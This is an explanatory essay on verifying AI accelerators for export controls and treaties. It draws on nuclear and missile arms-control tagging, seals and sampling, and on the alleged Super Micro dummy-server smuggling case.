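The United Nations (1994) described full knowledge of Iraq's dual-use items and a full account of its past weapons programmes as the baseline for all later monitoring. According to the United Nations, by 1995 the monitoring system combined an inventory of these items with regular inspections of the relevant sites. The inspections mattered because a tag on a fermenter can show that it is the one on the list, but not whether it is making vaccine or anthrax.

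No exact count of the tags is public. In 2004 a spokesman for UNMOVIC, the UN's second inspection body in Iraq, told the broadcaster RFE/RL that it had tagged "thousands" of pieces of equipment, including fermenters and chemical vessels. The United Nations (2006) judged that monitoring imports and exports had given high confidence that Iraq did not divert dual-use items to banned work. The inspectors were assessing their own system, and they credited the monitoring of trade rather than the tags.

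Iraq's decisions of 5 August 1998 halted the disarmament work, according to the United Nations (1998), and the inspectors left that December. A successor body, UNMOVIC, went in four years later. Early in 2003 it identified about 50 litres of mustard agent that its predecessor had put under seal at the Muthanna site in 1998, and began to destroy it, according to an inspection report reproduced by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. The recovery was successful but small, and inspectors can confirm mustard agent with a chemical test whatever the state of the seal.

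The second interruption was worse. UNMOVIC left in March 2003, shortly before the American-led invasion, and had not returned when its spokesman spoke to RFE/RL. He described its records as a snapshot that was losing value as people destroyed the sites. By September 2004, at least 42 engines from banned missiles had turned up in scrapyards outside Iraq. Much of the equipment may well have kept its tags, but no inspectors were there to read them.

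### Has anyone swapped a sealed item unnoticed?

Iran and North Korea removed seals openly, and the IAEA soon knew which equipment or material it could no longer vouch for, so the seals had worked as intended. A seal fails technically when it still looks intact after someone has opened the container and changed the contents. There seems to be no publicly documented case of a state defeating an IAEA seal this way.

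Weichselbraun reports that the IAEA's technicians consider the metal cap seal robust because nobody has defeated it in more than forty years of use. She contrasts this with a remark by Johnston, who led the Los Alamos tests on seals, that defeated seals are by definition never detected. His remark is slightly too strong, since a later measurement or a defector could expose a swap that inspection of the seal did not reveal. But he is right that a clean record is weak evidence, especially given how badly many other seals have done in independent tests. The public record therefore shows that seals reveal an open refusal, but it contains no estimate of how often a secret swap would succeed.

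The seals on Iran's uranium are currently in neither group. They may be intact, cut or buried under rubble, and the IAEA can't learn anything from them until an inspector gets close enough to look.

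## How are AI accelerators identified today, and has substitution already happened?

Inspectors can identify an AI chip, also called an AI accelerator, by testing it electronically as well as by reading its label. Electronic testing is possible because the chip is itself a computer, and inspectors never had that option with missiles. In the best-documented case of substitution so far, prosecutors allege a deception that could have fooled only inspectors who never switched the equipment on.

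### The layers of identity

An accelerator starts as a die, a piece of silicon a little bigger than a postage stamp. Manufacturers mount the die in a package with memory chips, fix the package to a board, and put the board in a server, often alongside seven others. Practice varies between makers, but the usual identifiers are as follows:

| Layer | Identifier | Who records it | Readable with the power off? |
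|---|---|---|---|
| Die | Factory chip number, stored in tiny fuses | Chip designer and its manufacturers | No |
| Die | Device key, a secret number stored in the chip | Chip designer, which keeps a matching public key | No |
| Package | Markings on the surface | Chip designer and packaging company | Yes, but usually only after removing the heat sink |
| Board | Serial number on a label and in a memory chip | Board maker | The label only, after opening the server |
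| Server | Serial number on the chassis and in the server's electronics | Server maker, and often the buyer | The label only |
| Box | Shipping and serial number labels | Server maker and carriers | Yes |

The factory chip number often identifies the silicon wafer the die came from and its position on the wafer, so the chip maker can look up the test results for that die. An owner can't simply rewrite a number stored in fuses. But inspectors would normally read it through the server's software, and an owner who controls the software could make it display a different number.

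A device key is harder to fake. The inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the inspector checks the signature with the matching public key, much as the IAEA checks its camera pictures. The number is new each time, so replaying an earlier answer doesn't work. Recent accelerators from Nvidia, the leading American designer of these chips, have device keys as part of Confidential Compute, a set of features for protecting customers' data while the chip processes it.

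The identifiers that are easiest to read are also the easiest to move. Anyone can photograph the label on a box or peel it off. A device key stays in the silicon, but checking it requires a working server, power and someone who knows how to run the test.

A genuine label on the chassis also doesn't identify the boards inside. An inspector needs a record of which die is on which board, and which boards are in which server. START similarly required owners to declare which missile stage was in which canister. With accelerators, different companies usually hold different parts of the record, and it goes out of date when a technician replaces a faulty board. A mismatch between the record and the hardware is a good reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove that anyone has diverted a chip.

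### The dummy servers

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The company is not a defendant. The account below is the prosecutors' version. Sun has pleaded guilty, but Liaw denies the charges and no jury has heard the evidence.

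The United States requires a licence to export advanced accelerators to China. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the defendants avoided this requirement by having a company in Southeast Asia, called Company-1 in the indictment, order servers as if for its own use. The servers went through Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan to Company-1, and a logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

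That rush was probably an attempt to get ahead of new American export restrictions. They were due to start on 13 May, according to Gerut (2026) in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China*. The indictment quotes a message in which Liaw urged an executive at Company-1 to speed up orders before that date.

The purchases had already attracted attention inside Super Micro, where Company-1 was the 11th largest customer in the 2024 financial year. According to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), the compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits, while Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted. Chang allegedly helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying. He also allegedly arranged for a "friendly"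 auditor to carry out an inspection in late 2024.

A stricter audit was due in August 2025, by which time the real servers had gone. The defendants allegedly filled rented warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas, packed in Super Micro's own boxes. Sun planned for about 100 people, forklift operators, meals and a shuttle bus to the hotel. Afterwards he told Liaw that the audit had covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. The Super Micro employee who should have examined them was away at entertainment that Company-1 had paid for. According to the television station KEYT, Sun provided photographs and videos of the staged servers instead.

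In December 2025 the Commerce Department sent an officer for a post-shipment verification, a visit to confirm that exported goods are where the exporter said they would be. Before the visit, Sun and a broker allegedly unpacked some of the same dummies, used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial number stickers, attached them to the dummies and their boxes, and repacked everything. Surveillance cameras filmed them. According to Gerut's account of the indictment, Sun introduced himself to the officer as "Michael" from Company-1's law firm and answered questions.

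In its announcement, the Justice Department did not say what first alerted investigators to the scheme, and it did not credit a check of serial numbers. It mentioned the camera footage and the defendants' encrypted messages, but investigators may have obtained both only after they knew where to look. Quartz (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had frozen all shipments to Company-1 by the time of the indictment, so officials presumably had suspicions before they made the case public.

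A lawyer interviewed in *Supermicro’s co-founder allegedly smuggled $2.5 billion in Nvidia-chipped servers to China* (Gerut, 2026) concluded that Super Micro's compliance staff apparently had not detected the scheme. This is slightly harsh, because the staff had reasonable suspicions, stopped shipments and asked for audits. The audits should have tested those suspicions but failed to.

Liaw and Sun both pleaded not guilty at first, Tom's Hardware reported. On 8 October 2026, Sun changed his plea to guilty on four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the plea was part of a deal with prosecutors, that Sun's sentencing is set for September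 2027, and that Chang has not appeared in court.

The court postponed Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer revealed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*). An investigation led by the company's independent directors found no evidence that current senior managers had known of the scheme. Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, has identified Company-1 as OBON, a firm in Bangkok. Quartz notes that US authorities have not publicly accused OBON of wrongdoing.

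### What kind of cheating was it, and what would have exposed it?

Of the four ways to get around a tag, this looks most like swapping if the stickers came from the real servers. If someone printed new stickers, it was counterfeiting, and the real servers in China may still have the same numbers on them. It is unclear from the Justice Department's account which happened. In both cases the result resembles the tagged missile canister that comes back to the depot with a decoy inside. The servers were on Super Micro's list all along and only their declared location was false, so they were not a hidden stockpile in the usual sense.

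A simple check would have exposed the dummies. An inspector could have picked a few servers at random, switched them on, and had each accelerator sign a random number with its device key. She could then have compared the signatures with the factory's record of which chips were in which server. A non-working replica would not have switched on. If all 2,107 units were dummies, one test would have been enough. If half had been genuine, testing seven would have given about a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one dummy (1 − 0.5⁷ ≈ 0.992).

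Opening a few servers might also have worked, depending on how much the replicas had inside, but even a more convincing replica would fail the key check. The inspector would have to disconnect the server from any network first. Otherwise, a working dummy could spoof the check by relaying her random number to the real accelerator in China and returning the right answer.

Company-1 could have objected that a warehouse has no suitable power supply. An eight-accelerator server can use around 10 kilowatts at full load, although an identity check needs far less. The inspector could require the owner to supply the power, as American planners proposed for their tag reader. She could also have her sample moved to a building with adequate power, as long as she travelled with it.

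A check would have helped in August 2025 only if the auditor had been there to carry it out. Photographs supplied by the people under inspection are little better evidence than their word. One attraction of checking accelerators remotely is that the check does not depend on a visitor whom the owner can distract or bribe.

### Checking where an accelerator is

In a remote location check, a trusted server sends the accelerator a random number over the internet. The accelerator signs it with its device key, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the time puts an upper limit on the distance:

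d ≤ c × (t − p) / 2

Here t is the time between sending the number and receiving the reply, p is the shortest time the accelerator needs to compute its answer, and c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. Suppose an owner declares that an accelerator is in Singapore. A trusted server there receives a valid reply after 5 milliseconds, including 1 millisecond of computation, so the accelerator must be within 600 kilometres of the server. It cannot be in Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 kilometres away, because a signal would need at least 17 milliseconds to go there and back. Trusted servers in several places can narrow the area further.

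Richard Garwin's timing defence for missile tags worked on the same principle, but he could specify exactly how long each tag would wait before answering. Internet delays vary because traffic takes detours and queues at busy points. A fast reply still shows that the accelerator is nearby, but a slow one may mean only that the network is busy.

The check also depends on the reply coming from the right accelerator. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that an owner could extract the key, leave a decoy in Singapore to answer with it, and move the accelerator elsewhere. They say laboratory tools might make this possible, such as laser scanning microscopes and focused ion beams, which can cut into a chip's circuits. They add that Nvidia did not design Confidential Compute to resist advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip. Reviewers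 had the same worry about Livermore's identity chip for missiles.

The seriousness of this weakness depends on the cost of extracting a key, for which Tee and Happel give no figure. Each accelerator has its own key, so a smuggler who found no shortcut would have to repeat the work for every one. A well-equipped national laboratory might manage it for a few chips of special interest, but doing it for all the accelerators in several thousand servers would be much harder.

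Smugglers also have a simpler option, which is to switch the accelerator off so that it can't reply to a location check. Company-1's cover story was that its servers were in boxes, and a check would have shown no activity in Southeast Asia, as expected for servers in storage. To counter this, the check would need a rule about how long an accelerator may go without replying before somebody visits.

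The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require exporters to equip advanced chips with a way of verifying their location. Export rules at the time could require a licence before shipment but did not require chips to confirm their location afterwards. In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software that estimates the location of its data-centre chips from the delay in their replies. Smugglers would not install it, though honest buyers might use it to show that their chips had not moved.

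### Fingerprints instead of keys

Tee and Happel propose replacing the stored key with a fingerprint of the hardware itself. No two processors are exactly alike, even if they share a design. In their 2022 paper *DRAWNAPART*, Laor, Mehanna and colleagues used small manufacturing variations to recognise graphics processors through a web browser, and warned that websites could use the method to track people. Nvidia's accelerators are descended from graphics processors, and people in the industry still call them GPUs.

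In arms control terms, such a fingerprint is an intrinsic tag. Computer engineers call it a physical unclonable function, a circuit or material whose random variations give each copy its own measurable identity. Despite the name, testing has to establish whether anyone can clone it.

The proposed check works as follows:

1. Before selling an accelerator, the maker runs a short program on it with many different starting numbers, called seeds. It stores the results as reference readings.
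2. Later, a trusted server chooses a seed that it has not used before and sends it to the accelerator.
3. The accelerator's many processing units then race one another. In each round, every unit waits for a delay determined by the seed, adds one to a shared counter, and notes the value it found there. Tiny hardware differences affect which unit gets there first.
4. After many rounds, the noted values form a long list, which is the fingerprint for that accelerator and that seed.
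5. The server compares the list with the stored ones by adding up the differences between them.

If xᵢ and yᵢ are the values at position i in two lists, the distance between the lists is

D = Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ|

A small distance suggests that both lists came from the same accelerator. Without a fresh seed, an owner could record the fingerprint once, move the accelerator, and keep sending the recording.

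Tee and Happel tested the program on 24 Nvidia H200 accelerators rented through a cloud service. They ran it ten times with each of two seeds on every device, making 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. For each device and seed, they used eight of the ten runs as reference readings and tried to identify the device from the other two. A single run matched the right device 98.8 per cent of the time. When they took the better match from a pair of runs, they identified the right device every time. A separate test on eight devices with 16 seeds confirmed that different seeds produce clearly different fingerprints.

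This is a promising start for a method that needs only software and no change to how the chips are made, but the sample was small. Even the perfect score for paired runs is statistically consistent with a true rate as low as 98.5 per cent. If the other 1.5 per cent were false alarms, each check of 10,000 accelerators would produce 150 of them. The Pentagon's target for the reflective particle tag was less than one error in a million.

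The test was also easier than the task an inspector would face. The program always chose the closest match among 24 known devices, so it would have matched an unknown 25th device to one of them. A real check would need a threshold beyond which the server rejects the reply, with measured rates of false acceptance and false rejection. Tee and Happel show that fingerprints from the same device are generally much closer together than those from different devices, but that repeated runs on one device occasionally differ a lot, and they do not propose a threshold. However, if the server is checking for a specific accelerator, it has to compare the reply with only that device's record, so a very large population may matter less than it first appears.

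Nobody yet knows how the fingerprints change as an accelerator ages. Tee and Happel list transport, switching off and on again, and temperature among the conditions they still need to test. An accelerator may run hot for years, and its fingerprint might drift. Drift with temperature was one reason the radio tag for missiles failed. *DRAWNAPART* reports that its method still worked under changing conditions, but that work covered personal computers and mobile devices. Nvidia does not publish the inner workings of its chips, so Tee and Happel developed their program by trial and error, and it is hard to predict from theory which conditions would affect the fingerprints.

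Resistance to imitation is also untested. The owner has the accelerator for years and can run the fingerprinting program on it repeatedly, perhaps collecting enough results to train a model that predicts the answers to new seeds. Tee and Happel suggest using several programs and keeping some hidden from the owner, who then can't prepare for them all. This would help, but the maker would have to run the hidden programs before the sale too, so that there are trusted results to compare with.

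Reference readings also take time. One seed takes about 23 seconds at eight runs per seed, so a different seed for every day of a five-year working life would require about 12 hours of measurement for each accelerator. A manufacturer could do this, but it would be a noticeable burden.

Timing is a greater obstacle to using the fingerprint for location. A run takes 2.9 seconds, but the signal travel times used to judge location are only a few milliseconds. An owner who made the program run 1 per cent faster, for example by raising the chip's clock speed, would gain 29 milliseconds. In that time a signal could travel to a point 4,350 kilometres away and back, much farther than from Singapore to Hong Kong. Tee and Happel recognise the danger, but they do not report how much the running time varied. Unless they can make the program much shorter or its running time extremely predictable, the fingerprint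 seems better suited to inspection in person, because an inspector with the server in front of her and the network cable unplugged would not need to time the reply.

She would still need a fingerprint taken before the sale. If no one fingerprinted the accelerator before it left the factory, she could take a first fingerprint on the spot, but she would have to confirm some other way, probably with the device key, that it was the accelerator on the list.

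## Which arms control lessons carry over to AI accelerators, and which do not?

A device key or fingerprint helps an inspector only if she has a right to enter the building and a list to check. Several proposals would give her both. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt the development of AI that far surpasses people. Owners would have to register any group of accelerators more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s and keep it in a declared building. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) makes a narrower proposal, under which American officials or accredited auditors would visit data centres to check whether exported chips are where the company reported them.

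Both plans require inspectors to tell whether the accelerator in the rack is the one on the list. Arms control inspectors had the same problem with missiles, and some of their solutions work better for accelerators than they did for weapons.

### Identify the part that carries the value

Fetter and Garwin wanted the tag on a tank's turret because a tank is worth little without its turret. The equivalent part of a server is the die, which does the calculating. The chassis, which holds the fans and power supply, is easy to replace.

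This lesson also applies to accelerators, and is easier to follow for them than for tanks because the die already has its own identifiers. The export plan still relies on labels. Inspectors would confirm serial numbers by eye on a random sample of chips, compare them with the company's inventory, and take photographs stamped with the time and place. The alleged dummy servers in Southeast Asia might have passed this check but failed a test of each sampled accelerator's device key.

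The draft treaty is vaguer. Its register would list "serial or other unique identifiers where available", which could mean a key or a sticker.

### Prefer a feature of the item to a label

A device key is much better than a sticker, but an owner might extract it, as Tee and Happel warned. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, doubt that the security features in current and upcoming accelerators would withstand a determined state. They mention a graduate student who used a laptop to break a certified Intel security module in 2020. Intel also reported 55 flaws that came to light in 2024 in its own and a competitor's security technologies. Makers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

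Most of these examples concern other kinds of chip, so they don't show how hard it would be to extract an accelerator's key, but they do suggest that a treaty between rival states should not rely on the key alone. A key may well be enough for export checks, where the opponent is more likely to be a smuggler than a national laboratory.

The alternative is a physical irregularity that nobody chose. The software fingerprints described earlier are one candidate, and optical tags are another. Wilson, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Authentication through residual attention-based processing of tampered optical responses*, propose a tag made of gold nanoparticles, which resembles a tiny reflective particle tag:

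1. The maker scatters the particles at random and photographs them through a microscope, which shows them as bright spots on a dark background.
2. A program measures each particle's radius and its distance from every other particle. If rᵢ and rⱼ are the positions of two particles, the distance between them is Dᵢⱼ = |rᵢ − rⱼ|. The maker stores the full table of distances.
3. An inspector later takes a new photograph, and the program compares the new table with the stored one.

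Shifting or turning the photograph doesn't change the distances between particles, so the camera doesn't have to be lined up as precisely as the old reader for reflective particle tags. Distinguishing tampering from ordinary wear is harder. Heat moves the particles slightly, whereas a forger might tear the tag and fill the gap with new particles. Wilson and colleagues trained a neural network to tell the two apart, and it was right 97.6 per cent of the time.

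That is a good result for a difficult task, but the tampering was largely a computer simulation. At that accuracy, an inspector who checked 300 tags would get about seven wrong answers. The pattern is also flat, so by Bauder's principles a forger could copy it, and a state with its own chip factory can print very fine patterns.

*Enhancing Co-packaging Optics Enabled Silicon Photonics Security Assurance Hardware Fingerprinting* (2026) describes a tag for chips that have optical data links inside the package. The maker prints a pattern of microscopic pillars, and unavoidable errors of less than 50 nanometres make each copy slightly different. A small change in a pillar's diameter shifts the wavelength at which the pattern resonates, so an inspector can identify the part by shining light on it and measuring the spectrum. A forger who stole the pattern's design would not learn the errors from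 it, because they arise during printing.

Both tags are hard to inspect in a working data centre, because a heat sink usually covers the package and an inspector would have to take the server apart to see the tag. Optical tags therefore seem better suited to factories, customs warehouses and repair shops, while electronic checks suit servers already in their racks.

### Bind the chip to its enclosure

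Livermore's Cornerstone chip had no physical connection to the missile it identified. Sandia National Laboratories later designed a way to create one. Its October 2010 patent application, *Hardware device to physical structure binding and authentication*, describes a device with a physical unclonable function in its circuits. The device combines the function's output with a measurement it receives from the surrounding structure, and uses the resulting value to answer an inspector's challenge.

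In a simplified example, the chip's own value is 1011 and the enclosure's is 0110. The circuit compares them digit by digit and writes 1 wherever they differ, which gives 1101. If someone moves the chip to an enclosure with the value 0011, the result is 1000, and the chip gives the wrong answer. Real values would be much longer, and the circuit would have to correct for small differences between one measurement and the next.

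For an accelerator, the structure could be the server's case or a cover over the board. An inspector could then confirm with one electronic test that the right chip was in the right enclosure. But the binding would also break whenever a technician legitimately replaced the enclosure, and someone trustworthy would have to record a new value. The application describes a design but gives no test results, so it is unclear how well the method would survive years of heat and vibration.

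Seals on racks are a simpler way to keep a chip where an inspector found it, but nobody seems to have published a detailed design for them. The nearest proposal, from Baker and colleagues, is to put monitoring devices in tamper-evident enclosures and routinely inspect a random sample. They list tamper-proof enclosures for whole servers among the unsolved engineering problems.

Seals are difficult to use in a data centre. If 100,000 accelerators were housed in 12,500 servers, and each server needed one hands-on repair a year, technicians would open about 34 servers a day. An inspector could not attend every repair, and the IAEA's present practice does not let an operator both apply and remove the same seal. An electronic seal would help, because inspectors could check its log against the repair records. The rack would also need openings for cables and cooling pipes, and each could provide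 a way to bypass the seal.

Seals would be more useful on equipment that nobody needs to touch, such as spare boards and boxed servers awaiting installation. An inspector could test a server, seal its box, and check only the seal on her next visit. If Company-1's servers really had been in storage, seals would have been an easy way to prove it.

### Take the reference reading at the factory

Starting the record at the factory leaves less time for someone to swap an item before its first reading. For accelerators, this would mean recording each die's key, and ideally a fingerprint or optical tag, before the part leaves the plant. Inspectors would have few plants to watch. Scher and colleagues say that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and they think only two or three of its plants can make the type used in most accelerators. Their treaty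 would track accelerators from fabrication onwards and halt production wherever tracking is impossible.

The arrangement resembles the gate at Votkinsk, except that American inspectors there took their own measurements, while the key list for accelerators would come from the chip maker. In an agreement between the United States and China, one side would often have reason to distrust that company. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe problems with chip-based checks. A dishonest maker could put the same key in two chips, and each would pass unless inspectors happened to test both. Inspectors from both sides would need either to be present when the maker recorded the keys or to take a separate fingerprint themselves.

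It is too late to track accelerators already in use from the time they were made. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre processors in 2023 alone, but they hope inspectors could trace many existing chips afterwards. START likewise accepted a weaker check on missiles that already existed. The passage of time helps more with accelerators than with missiles, because accelerators typically have a useful life of only a few years. If tracking began now, untracked chips would gradually make up a smaller share of the world's computing power.

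### Test that the item is real

The hardest step in verifying warheads was confirming that an object really was a warhead, because any convincing measurement risked revealing the design. The equivalent step may be the easiest for accelerators, because an inspector can give the chip a calculation and time it, which isn't possible with a missile.

A speed test catches a decoy that contains a stolen key but no accelerator. An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second at a common level of precision, so a test of 10¹⁷ operations would take it about 100 seconds at full speed, or somewhat longer in practice. A decoy with an ordinary processor that managed a trillion operations a second would need more than a day. As with the key check, the inspector must first disconnect the server from the network.

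The owner would want to remove its customers' data before the test and examine the inspector's program. These conditions are reasonable and much less demanding than the information barriers that warhead measurements need.

A speed test can't show what an accelerator is used for the rest of the time. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) points out that the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, while the same cluster of processors can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. UN inspectors in Iraq had the same problem with fermenters, which have both civilian and weapons uses.

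The test also would not show whether someone had altered the chip's security circuits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates ordinary physical inspection as deployable now. But it cites an AI audit framework whose highest level includes destroying sample hardware to examine it. The framework's designers consider that level not yet feasible.

### Sample at random and at short notice

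Suppose an owner declares 100,000 accelerators, eight to a server, and 1,000 of them are dummies. Inspectors pick 300 from the list at random and test each one's key and speed. By the sampling formula given earlier, the chance of finding at least one dummy is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The inspectors therefore have about a 95 per cent chance of exposing the cheat after testing 0.3 per cent of the accelerators.

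Now suppose the inspectors read only the labels, and the owner has moved the genuine labels to the dummies. All 300 labels would match the list, and even reading all 100,000 would not reveal the swap.

In another version, all the declared accelerators are genuine, but the owner has 1,000 more that it never declared. The inspectors test 300 keys and get 300 correct answers. Again, a larger sample would not help, because the inspectors choose only from the declared accelerators.

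| What the owner has done | Chance of detection from 300 labels | Chance of detection from 300 key and speed tests |
|---|---|---|
| Put genuine labels on 1,000 dummies | 0 | About 95 per cent |
| Hidden 1,000 undeclared accelerators elsewhere | 0 | 0 |

Inspectors would also do much better to test one accelerator in each of 300 servers than all eight in each of 38 (304 in total), although the second method would be quicker. A fake server probably contains no real accelerators, so the 1,000 dummies would fill just 125 of the 12,500 servers. The chance of choosing at least one of these in a sample of 38 servers would be only about 32 per cent (1 − 0.99³⁸).

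Testing 300 servers for an hour each would take 2,400 accelerator-hours. At $2 an hour, a rental price that Baker and colleagues use, the lost time would be worth about $4,800. The cost could be much higher if the servers were in the middle of a large training run, which might have to stop when one of them went offline.

Short notice matters more for accelerators than for missiles because accelerators are easier to move. The draft treaty suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any declared cluster within 12 hours of arriving at an international airport. That might be long enough for the owner to bring borrowed accelerators back. The inspectors could have someone watch the gates from when they announce the visit, as in the buddy tag scheme, and name the 300 accelerators only after arriving.

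An owner might also say that a missing accelerator had just left for another site. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, suggests requiring each site to keep an accelerator for a minimum period before shipping it on. Any accelerator that arrived within that period would then have to be in the building.

### Layer checks that don't fail together

Baker, who later led the RAND study of verification, sets out the fullest scheme for applying nuclear methods to accelerators. He presents it as evidence that such a system is possible and does not recommend it as a policy. It follows an accelerator through its whole life:

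- At the factory, instruments on the chip-making machines count production. Inspectors look for undeclared purchases of materials and monitor what leaves the gate.
- During transport, cameras watch the accelerators and satellite receivers track the vehicles.
- At data centres and stores, inspectors name random identifiers and ask to see those accelerators. They examine another random sample for tampering, count the chips in the server rooms, and check the building for hidden rooms.
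- At the end, inspectors watch the accelerators' destruction. Alternatively, the owner could have to store them until they were obsolete.
- Throughout, inspectors can interview staff and receive tips.

Baker counts at least five layers of defence against a large stock of hidden accelerators and three against tampering. He thinks some of them would have at least a 90 per cent chance of detecting a serious violation. He bases this estimate on the record of similar nuclear methods, since nobody has tried the scheme on accelerators.

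Layers add protection only if one trick can't defeat several of them. In the dummy server case, the labels and the photographs both came from people allegedly running the scheme, so together they were hardly better than either alone. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that both sides monitor the gates of data centres, as inspectors did at missile plants under START. It would probably also let inspectors install their own cameras, pointed at the chips to show whether anyone removed, added or altered them. The inspectors' own cameras are a more independent check than photographs from the host.

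None of the checks inside declared buildings would find the 1,000 undeclared accelerators in the example. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find, and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about data centres with 1,000 chips and expect that those with fewer than 100 would be quite difficult to find. Baker's factory monitoring would be the best protection here, because every accelerator that inspectors counted at the factory gate would have to be accounted for later.

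Inspectors would depend mostly on people to find accelerators that escaped the count. The 2025 study by Baker and colleagues proposes six largely independent layers of verification, three of which are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. The nuclear record supports this emphasis. Before 1991, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in buildings next to those the IAEA inspected. Baker found that intelligence tips were the main or only reason the agency began investigating undeclared sites in Syria, North Korea and Iran.

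A tip is useful only if someone acts on it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who studied 33 arms control treaties, observe that states tend not to demand a special inspection when the suspect has a powerful ally. They propose that unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically. This could work for accelerators on a monitored network or power supply, but probably not for a well-hidden cluster.

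### Plan for repairs and lost records

A missile can sit in its canister for years, but accelerators break, and technicians replace them. Suppose 1 per cent of the genuine accelerators in the example are broken on the day of the inspection. A sample of 300 would then contain about three dummies and three broken accelerators. None of the six would respond to the inspector's check, and the owner could say that all six were broken.

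One remedy is to require the owner to list broken accelerators before the inspectors choose their sample. Inspectors could then send a few of those that do not respond to a laboratory. The draft treaty also counts a broken accelerator as a working one until officials certify its destruction, and normally forbids the owner to salvage its parts. These rules are sensible because otherwise the easiest way for an owner to explain the absence of an accelerator sent abroad would be to say it had been scrapped.

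The draft treaty's timetable is less suitable. Owners would update the register at least every 90 days. With 34 repairs a day, technicians could have opened about a quarter of the servers between updates. START gave owners five days to report changes, even though missiles moved far less often. Data centres already track their equipment electronically, so a daily record of replacements seems achievable. The draft also requires 14 days' notice and approval before any transfer. If that applied to a single replacement board, each site would need a stock of spares that inspectors had already tested.

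Accelerators have an advantage if the records lapse, because inspectors can still check each one's key against the factory's list without depending on a seal that someone may have cut. They can also repeat the speed test. But these tests don't show what an accelerator did during the gap, or what happened to one that is no longer there. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on a cycle of 6 to 24 months, so even a six-month gap could conceal important work.

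### How good is the nuclear comparison?

Baker argues that, with substantial preparation, the main foreseeable problems of checking AI hardware would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have already managed. For each problem, he looks for a nuclear agreement that worked despite an equal or greater difficulty. He did most of this research as a contractor with OpenAI's policy research team.

On secrecy, he notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their missile bases were. New START inspectors counted the objects on the front of a missile through a soft cover that concealed their design. A company worried about its trade secrets could ask for similar precautions. On private ownership, he points out that the IAEA already inspects many commercial nuclear plants.

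The difference in scale looks much worse at first. New START covered hundreds of missiles on each side, while accelerators number in the millions. Baker estimates the yearly number of checks with a version of the sampling formula:

checks = log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N)

The number of accelerators inspectors must check depends on the desired chance of detection, the number needed for a serious violation, and the total number. Baker chose a deliberately high total of 2.5 billion. For a 90 per cent chance of detecting a violation that needs 100,000 accelerators, inspectors would have to check about 58,000 a year. If a violation needed only 10,000, they would have to check about 580,000 a year. For comparison, the IAEA verifies 25,000 seals and examines about 140,000 other items a year, by Baker's rough count.

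If there are 10 million accelerators in total, by the same formula inspectors would need only about 2,300 checks to detect a violation that requires 10,000 of them. The total number of accelerators therefore does not make inspection impractical. The size of a serious violation may be a bigger problem, because it shrinks as developers need less computing power to reach a given level of capability. If 1,000 accelerators were enough, inspectors would need about 23,000 checks.

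Quick obsolescence thus has two effects: old accelerators matter less as faster ones appear, but better software makes every accelerator more capable.

Baker concludes with "qualified optimism" that depends on major conditions. Engineers would first have to develop secure and affordable ways to check hardware without exposing private data. States would also need to start with a limited system that they could expand later. He acknowledges that AI has no obvious equivalent to the telltale particles that enrichment plants scatter. Nuclear inspectors have also never had to verify what software a computer was running.

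McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, reports that some experts consider the comparison with nuclear arms control a distraction from the new rules that AI needs. He sees some value in it, but stresses that governments control nuclear weapons while private companies lead AI development, and that many AI technologies are easy to copy. Ease of copying is a strong objection to controlling AI models, which are files, but a much weaker one to tracking accelerators, which only a few factories can make.

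*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares 24 of the agency's tools with possible AI versions. The tool closest to an accelerator register is the itemised list of nuclear material that each facility must submit. Krawec rates the AI version as having low feasibility for now because no international body has the power to demand it, a problem that better tags would not solve.

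Andersson Sundén and colleagues are concerned about staffing. International inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. This pay gap would be a serious problem for an inspectorate that had to judge whether a model was dangerous. Testing keys and examining boards is closer to a technician's job, so it should be easier to recruit for.

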